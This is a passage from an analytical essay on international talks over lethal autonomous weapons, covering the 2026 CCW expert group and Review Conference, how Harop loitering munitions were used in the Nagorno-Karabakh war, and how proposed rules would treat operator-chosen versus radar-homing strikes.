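The group's mandate ran until 2026. Before its last session, Belgium warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegates delete one paragraph after another until nobody objects, according to WILPF. The delegates finished late at night and adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. It was the first text on autonomous weapons that all 128 member states had accepted, according to a Reuters report that the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az carried in Russian as *В ООН согласовали принципы применения «роботов-убийц»*. In a United Nations (2026) transcript, another speaker congratulates in den Bosch on getting the group to agree.

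Under the text, people must keep responsible command over these weapons and cannot transfer responsibility to a machine, and states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. The text does not cover weapons whose users decide on the specific target and the timing of the attack, so it would exclude the Bayraktar TB2. In a paper for the review conference, the ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on any bans. The ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably.

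On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution urging CCW states to move on to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel voted against, and China abstained.

That majority had no binding effect on the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The fullest account of its decision is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from a Japanese news site that worked from the adopted UN document. The countries arrived with very different plans:

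| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW states | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft mandate in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
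| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal nature remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

The United States argued that governments could put a non-binding text into effect at once and revise it as technology changed. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The seven countries answered that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations, since further discussion would only repeat the old arguments.

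The decision goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the group must now write the instrument itself rather than just its "elements". But the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group must also recommend, by consensus, whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore block it in the group in 2028 or, if that fails, at the meeting of states that follows.

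The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The conference's members could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and the objectors are not named in its final document.

### Newer wars have taken Karabakh's place

Karabakh has largely dropped out of news coverage of the talks. When the expert group finished in September 2026, Reuters said that armies were already using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It named the same three places in a November report, which the Azerbaijani site Vesti.az published in Russian as *В ООН отложили решение по «роботам-убийцам»*. Vesti.az did not add Karabakh to the list in either article. According to the November report, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed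 them. Foulkes (2026) named the same three opponents in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* for NPR.

The list of wars is Reuters' summary of what worried people at the talks, so an individual delegation may still have cited Karabakh. Campaigners have also pointed to newer events. WILPF's report on the first 2026 session mentions a public controversy a few weeks earlier involving the US Department of War.

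Supporters of a treaty also have less need to cite any particular war than they did in 2021, when opponents were still saying that autonomous weapons did not exist. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, written for the November conference, calls them "already a reality". The United States likewise took their use for granted in its proposal, arguing that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly.

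## Is the war good evidence for a treaty?

Most critics of the lessons drawn from Karabakh were writing about military technology, and few mentioned a treaty. Their objections weaken some of the arguments for a treaty but not others.

### People still chose the targets

In the week the war ended, Axios described how cheap armed drones had helped Azerbaijan destroy Armenia's tanks, then discussed fully autonomous drones. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought fears of such "slaughterbots" were overstated for the foreseeable future. He expected the overwhelming majority of military investment in AI, and possibly all of it, to go elsewhere.

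His forecast was about investment and didn't address how Azerbaijani crews picked their targets. But Axios treated full autonomy as a future development, which supports the objection that a war fought with piloted drones and supervised munitions is poor evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

In *Beware the Hype*, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2021) come close to making that objection explicitly. They compared the wars in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and Karabakh and concluded that people played a pivotal role in operating every kind of weapon in all four. The drones that attacked air defences in the opening wave did what fighter jets used to do, and pilots flew them from control centres. The three work at the Defense AI Observatory in Hamburg, which is part of a project to build AI decision tools for fighting air defences, so they have no obvious reason to play down military AI.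 But their conclusion is rather sweeping because it includes Libya, where the UN panel had reported munitions that needed no link to an operator.

The best reply is Bode and Watts's point that a person in the loop may have little chance to use their judgement. A CSET researcher told an event that week that defence research on AI aims to assist people rather than replace them, but assistance can also weaken control.

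The objection that people were approving the strikes nearly defeats any case that relies on Karabakh alone to show that autonomous weapons are already in use. It doesn't affect the argument that an army could later remove the operator, and the argument about weak human control starts from the same fact.

### The technology was old

According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, Ulrike Franke objected that the munitions in Libya were nothing new and gave Karabakh as her main example. In her view, the only new thing about Libya was that a UN report had called such munitions "lethal autonomous weapon systems".

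She is right about the history. Her objection refutes headlines about a first "killer robot", but it hardly weakens the case for a treaty, because Bode and Watts are worried about the gradual acceptance of such weapons.

That reply needs evidence that human control has weakened over time, and the Israeli munitions fit that trend poorly. If IAI's account is right, the Harop is under closer control than the older Harpy, because an operator picks its targets. The range of targets did grow, from radars alone to tanks, command posts and even a bus. The Harop's history is therefore better evidence for concern about what these weapons may attack than for a steady decline in human control.

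### Drones did not win the war alone

Michael Kofman, who studies the Russian military at the American research organisation CNA, called Azerbaijan's use of drones more an evolution in air power than a revolution (Kofman 2020, *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*). He thought the war mostly confirmed what aircraft can do to a large ground force with poor air defences. Armenia had bought old Osa air-defence systems from Jordan instead of more advanced equipment. It lacked good defensive lines to fall back to, and it had barely adapted since Azerbaijan used loitering munitions against it in 2016. Kofman thought Armenia could have done better but would probably have lost anyway.

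Jack Watling and Sidharth Kaushal reached a similar view during the war, in *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. They wrote that none of Azerbaijan's new weapons was transformative by itself. The TB2s also found targets for ordinary artillery and rocket launchers, and Azerbaijan aimed an Israeli-made ballistic missile at a bridge that carried Armenian reinforcements. Borchert and colleagues blame the exaggeration partly on what they call "warstreaming", the publication of live footage from the battlefield. Drones film their own successes, while electronic warfare and good communications between units are hard to see. They argue that the winners in all four wars were those who had connected their weapons, sensors and command posts.

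This objection somewhat weakens the argument about cheap weapons that spread. A government or an armed group would not get Azerbaijan's results just by buying fifty Harops, and Azerbaijan also had considerable Turkish support. But the same critics also give good evidence for the argument. Kofman wrote that drones give small and middle powers air power at a steep discount and were spreading faster than the defences against them. RUSI pointed out that Azerbaijan, on a defence budget of under $2 billion, had managed precise strikes far behind the front, which were once thought possible only for great powers. It put the price of a Harpy at around $70,000, so a hundred would cost about $7 million. Even a very small share of military spending could therefore buy a lot of them, which makes Horowitz's forecast about budgets less reassuring than it sounds.

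The legal and ethical arguments for a treaty don't depend on who won the war or how. States banned blinding lasers before those weapons had determined the outcome of any war.

### What harmed civilians in Stepanakert

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, investigated Azerbaijan's attacks on Stepanakert, the capital of Nagorno-Karabakh. The civilian harm it documented there came from rockets, artillery and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, rather than from loitering munitions. According to RUSI, Armenia fired Tochka-U and Scud-B missiles at cities such as Ganja because it could not hit specific military targets. Half of all Scud-Bs can be expected to miss by more than 900 metres, compared with about 10 metres for the Israeli missile that Azerbaijan used.

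The war gives opponents of a treaty some support. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that weapons do. The fighting in Karabakh suggests that accurate weapons can spare civilians if armies use them in place of inaccurate ones, but Azerbaijan shelled Stepanakert even though it had accurate weapons.

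Accuracy is also a separate matter from who chooses the target. An operator-guided Harop that hits a radar doesn't show how well software would tell a soldier from a civilian. In the Verge article that Rešlová reprints, Zachary Kallenborn observed that a child in the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, so a weapon that looks for radars is unlikely to attack one, whereas image-recognition software might take the child for a soldier. The war produced no known case of software making that mistake, so it offers very little support for the argument that autonomous weapons endanger civilians.

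### Two Harop strikes under the proposed rules

A treaty's effect in Karabakh would have depended on how the Harop found its targets. An operator might have seen an S-300 radar on the video feed and selected it. If the Harop has a radar-homing mode, which is uncertain, the crew could instead have sent it to circle an area and attack any enemy air-defence radar that switched on.

Besides proposing bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, the ICRC proposed limits in August 2021 on all other autonomous weapons. These weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and away from civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene. By the ICRC's definition, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

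The operator's strike falls outside that definition, so only the ordinary laws of war apply to it. The radar-homing strike falls within it and would probably be lawful but restricted. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among the objects that are military by nature. The people operating the radar would very likely die, but the proposed ban covers weapons aimed directly at people, not weapons aimed at equipment with people around it. The crew launching the Harop would have to set a time limit well short of its nine-hour endurance and keep a working link so they could call off the strike. They would also have to draw the search area with care, because a radar seeker can't detect houses and the S-300 that loitering munitions destroyed early in the war stood near a village, Shushikend.

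The expert group's texts lead to much the same result in a different way. The draft the group took into 2026, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any system that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Under that wording, a Harop with an unused radar-homing mode would count as autonomous even when an operator picked every target. By September 2026, delegates were working on an exception for attacks in which the personnel themselves determine "the specific target or specific group of targets".

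States disagreed about how wide the exception should be, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway thought it should cover one particular vehicle, or one convoy on one road, and should also require the personnel to have settled the circumstances of the attack. Israel, where IAI builds the Harop, said the essential question was who determined the target, and opposed any condition about the moment of engagement. On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record that a weapon still falls within the definition if people choose only a category of targets and the system decides which objects in that category to attack.

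For example, the text would apply if the crew flew a biplane decoy towards the front and let a Harop attack whichever radar responded, but not if they had already located a particular radar and sent the Harop to home in on it at a set time.

| Who or what picks the target | ICRC proposals, 2021 | Expert group's text, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator selects a radar on video | Left alone | Left alone |
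| Crew names one radar in advance and the Harop homes in on it | Probably left alone | Left alone if the crew also sets the timing |
| Harop attacks any matching radar in an area | Restricted | Restricted |
| Software picks out a bus carrying soldiers | Not allowed, because a bus is not military by nature | Restricted, but not ruled out by type of target |
| Software picks out people | Banned | No specific ban |

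A Harop reportedly did hit a bus in April 2016. In its working paper, the ICRC also used the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes, though it did not mention Karabakh. The ICRC complained that the July draft no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. That limit would not have prevented the 2016 strike if, as seems likely, an operator was guiding the Harop.

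Lawyers disagree about whether the crew in the radar-homing case could meet their existing obligations. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The ICRC holds that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, replies that this is impossible because there is no specific target to verify then. With a Harpy, he argues, people decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and store their signatures, and the weapon completes the verification by matching a signal. His argument seems sound for an isolated radar. Near Shushikend, the crew would also have had to weigh the danger to the villagers, which no signal-matching device can do, so the limits on area would matter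 most there.

### Telling the two strikes apart

The two strikes would look the same from the ground, just as Kallenborn said of a Kargu-2 with and without an operator. Even examining a weapon's insides won't always show what it could do, Arthur Holland Michel wrote in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He was roughly as skeptical of manufacturers' boasts about AI as of users' assurances that a person was in control. He guessed that the Kargu-2s in Libya could pick out moving objects on video but lacked much of what people usually mean by autonomy.

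His point weakens both sides of the argument about Karabakh. Outsiders cannot use the wreckage to check Joël Postma's statement that a Harop "picked up the radar signal", or the makers' statements that an operator approves each target. The makers' version is still more likely, but outsiders cannot know that people approved every strike in 2020.

The difficulty is more serious for a treaty, which would restrict the same Harop in one strike and leave it alone in the other. The evidence that could distinguish the two strikes, such as mission files and records of the operator's commands, belongs to the army that attacked. Azerbaijan chose which footage to publish. The July 2026 draft would have required these weapons to be traceable and explainable, which might at least have obliged armies to build systems that keep usable records. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes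 to the draft, and the adopted text omits those requirements, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Turkey added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

Holland Michel concluded that rules built on a broad definition of autonomy would be hard to enforce, but he urged states to study verification before the 2021 review conference. Some rules would be easier to check than others. If states allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects such as radars and tanks, an attacker that destroyed a bus would have to show that a person chose the target or admit to breaking the rule. This is a practical reason to restore the limit that the ICRC wants, in addition to the humanitarian one.

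Exports are easier to observe than software, and Azerbaijan imported its Harops from Israel. Under the December 2025 draft, states were not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related issues from the revised draft of 3 September 2026, which Austria and Brazil regretted. According to a United Nations transcript, Armenia told the meeting that it would have welcomed text on transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities and on the risk of diversion. Even the older wording would probably not have stopped Israel's sales, because a Harop can be used lawfully. Still, the spread of these weapons is the danger Karabakh illustrates best, and the expert group did little about it.

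### Did Karabakh preview autonomous war?

Kelsey Atherton wrote in 2021 that loitering munitions previewed "the autonomous future of warfare". Borchert and colleagues, writing in the same year, saw no such preview in Karabakh or the other three wars. The war in Ukraine should help decide between these views, but only if analysts distinguish terminal guidance from target selection. Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target someone has already chosen, while target selection is the choice of that target. According to its maker, the Harop had terminal guidance in 2020 but left target selection to its operator.

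Early in Russia's full-scale invasion, Intimacies of Remote Warfare wrote that Ukraine's TB2s and Russia's Lancets had some autonomous functions, but that nobody considered these weapons fully autonomous. Roughly the same was true in Karabakh. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint described growing concern about "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Six months later, Human Rights Watch referred to growing reports that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, but did not name any specific weapon or battle.

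These descriptions suggest that AI has a larger part in such weapons than it had in 2020. They don't establish that software rather than a pilot is choosing targets in Ukraine. A drone that loses its radio link and continues towards a tank its pilot has picked is doing what IAI says a Harop does in its final dive, and the expert group's text would probably not restrict it. If that is what "semi-autonomous" mostly means in Ukraine, Karabakh was an early example of a kind of war that has since become common, in which machines finish attacks on targets that people have chosen. Atherton's forecast would come true only if machines did more than this, and the reports from 2026 are too general to show whether they do.
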